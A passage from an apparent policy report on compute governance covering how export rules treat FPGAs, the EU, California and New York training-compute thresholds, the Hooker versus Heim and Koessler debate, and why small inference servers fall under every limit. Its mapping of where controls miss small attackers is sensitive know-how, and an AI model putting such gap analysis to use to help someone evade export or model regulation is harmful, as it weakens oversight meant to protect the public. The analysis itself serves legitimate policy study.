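The 2022 and 2023 rules both cover FPGAs, listing them as "field-programmable logic devices" alongside GPUs and ASICs. The 2023 rule measures them by the same TPP and density, and even a large FPGA is far below the limit. The V80 has a TPP of 600 at its top 8-bit rating, while the rule starts to apply at 1,600.

TPP is also a poor measure of FPGAs. The 2022 text counted many kinds of operations, including operations on individual bits. The Bureau of Industry and Security simplified the count in 2023 to multiplications followed by additions. This is sensible for GPUs, but it gives almost no information about how well an FPGA can run a network made of lookup tables, such as the particle-physics network that produces an output in 147 nanoseconds.

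Older rules use different measures for FPGAs. One entry on the US control list covers FPGAs with more than 700 input and output connections, or with serial links that can send at least 500 gigabits a second in total. The V80's network ports carry about 800 gigabits a second each way, so its chip appears to exceed the serial-link limit and would need a license for export to China on national security grounds. FPGAs with 200 to 700 connections fall under a much weaker entry, aimed mainly at countries such as Iran and North Korea.

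These older entries measure how much data an FPGA can exchange with the outside world, which is a good guide to its value in radar or communications equipment. None of them measures how well it runs a neural network.

Writers on AI governance say little about FPGAs. *AI Chips* (Khan and Mann, 2020), an early guide for policymakers, describes them as mostly useful for running trained models. Sastry and colleagues define AI chips as high-end data-center chips aimed at AI, which leaves out most FPGAs. The Atlantic Council discusses them at length, but mainly as a supply-chain risk for US weapons and industry.

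For general AI, this lack of attention is reasonable. A TPP limit low enough to cover the V80 would also cover many gaming cards and do very little to slow a leading developer. For weapons, however, a small FPGA can be enough, so a rule based on who the buyer is and what they are building makes more sense than one based on the chip's speed. Such rules are hard to enforce, as the Xilinx chip in Russia's Lancet drone shows.

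### Thresholds on training compute

Other laws regulate models instead of chips, and use training compute to decide which models they cover. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold because of their abilities or number of users.

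California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law places its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety plan, on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and takes effect in January 2027.

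By the estimates in earlier sections, Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold but below California's. DeepSeek-V3 and the DNA model Evo 2 are below both. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which Evo 2 would have exceeded by a factor of 22. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

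#### Hooker's objection

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that compute thresholds predict risk poorly, mainly because the relationship between compute and ability keeps changing. She points out that Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which was released only a year earlier. By the six-times rule, Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, five times as much as Llama 3 8B.

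A fixed compute threshold therefore becomes outdated quickly. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be matched in about two years by one trained with 10²⁵, and California's law would not apply to the later model.

Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, so any threshold is partly arbitrary. She suggests moving the threshold as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk. At the time she led the research lab of Cohere, a company that trains language models and has a commercial interest in lighter regulation, but her examples are easy to check.

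#### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept much of this but argue that compute is still the best available measure for choosing which models to examine more closely. Regulators should then use tests of those models to decide what their developers must do. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, outsiders can check the estimate, and the measure spares small developers the cost of safety tests. No test of dangerous abilities has all those advantages, since a model has to exist before anyone can test it.

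This is a good answer to Hooker if the threshold is only meant to find the models most likely to have new abilities. The leading developers use the most compute, and the first model with a dangerous ability will probably come from one of them. The answer is weaker for models that reach the same ability later with less compute. The European law handles these models better than California's because the Commission can add models below the threshold, although officials have to notice them first.

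#### Models that gain ability while running

Both laws count the compute used in training, but a finished model can do more if it has longer to work. In AISI's tests, a larger token budget let the best models complete hacking tasks that were about seven times as long, with no additional training.

For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, processing the larger budget of 50 million tokens takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly one millionth of its training compute. Adding the compute from a single task to the legal total would therefore barely change it, even though that compute can make a large difference to what the model achieves.

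Regulators can deal with this for models above the threshold by requiring tests with large token budgets, but those tests might never be run on models below it. Sastry and colleagues suggest that regulators could also look for the organizations with the most capacity to run models. That would help find someone running a million agents, but not someone running a hundred.

### A limit that catches large developers but no small attacker

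The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a license exemption for small buyers. The government abandoned the rule before companies had to comply with most of it. According to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025), sellers could send each eligible buyer chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year without a license, or about 1,700 H100s. A developer would have needed a license to buy a cluster like DeepSeek's, with 2,048 chips and a combined TPP of 32 million, within a year.

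An eight-H100 server, which is enough for an attacker to run many copies of Kimi K2.6, has a combined TPP of about 127,000, or 0.5% of the exemption. The table shows how far it is from several limits, assuming 35% utilization for training:

| Limit | What it would take to reach it |
|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule exemption (26.9 million TPP a year) | 212 such servers |
| November 2026 remote-access rule (12 million TPP) | 95 such servers |
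| EU threshold (10²⁵ FLOP) | 114 years of training on one server |
| California threshold (10²⁶ FLOP) | About 1,140 years of training on one server |

Running a finished model takes far less computation than training one. Processing 100 million tokens with Kimi K2.6, as in AISI's simulated network attacks, takes about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, around a millionth of the European threshold.

If regulators lowered the limits enough to cover such a server, nearly all the owners affected would be companies, universities and others with ordinary uses for them. The chips Nvidia is making in 2026 would fill more than 700,000 eight-chip servers. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such controls, partly to protect privacy. Lower limits would also not affect servers that people already own.

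Hardware limits therefore work much better for slowing or monitoring a large developer than for stopping a small attacker. Governments have a better chance of stopping small attackers through the paid services and rental firms that many of them use, or by influencing a developer's decision whether to publish a model's parameters.
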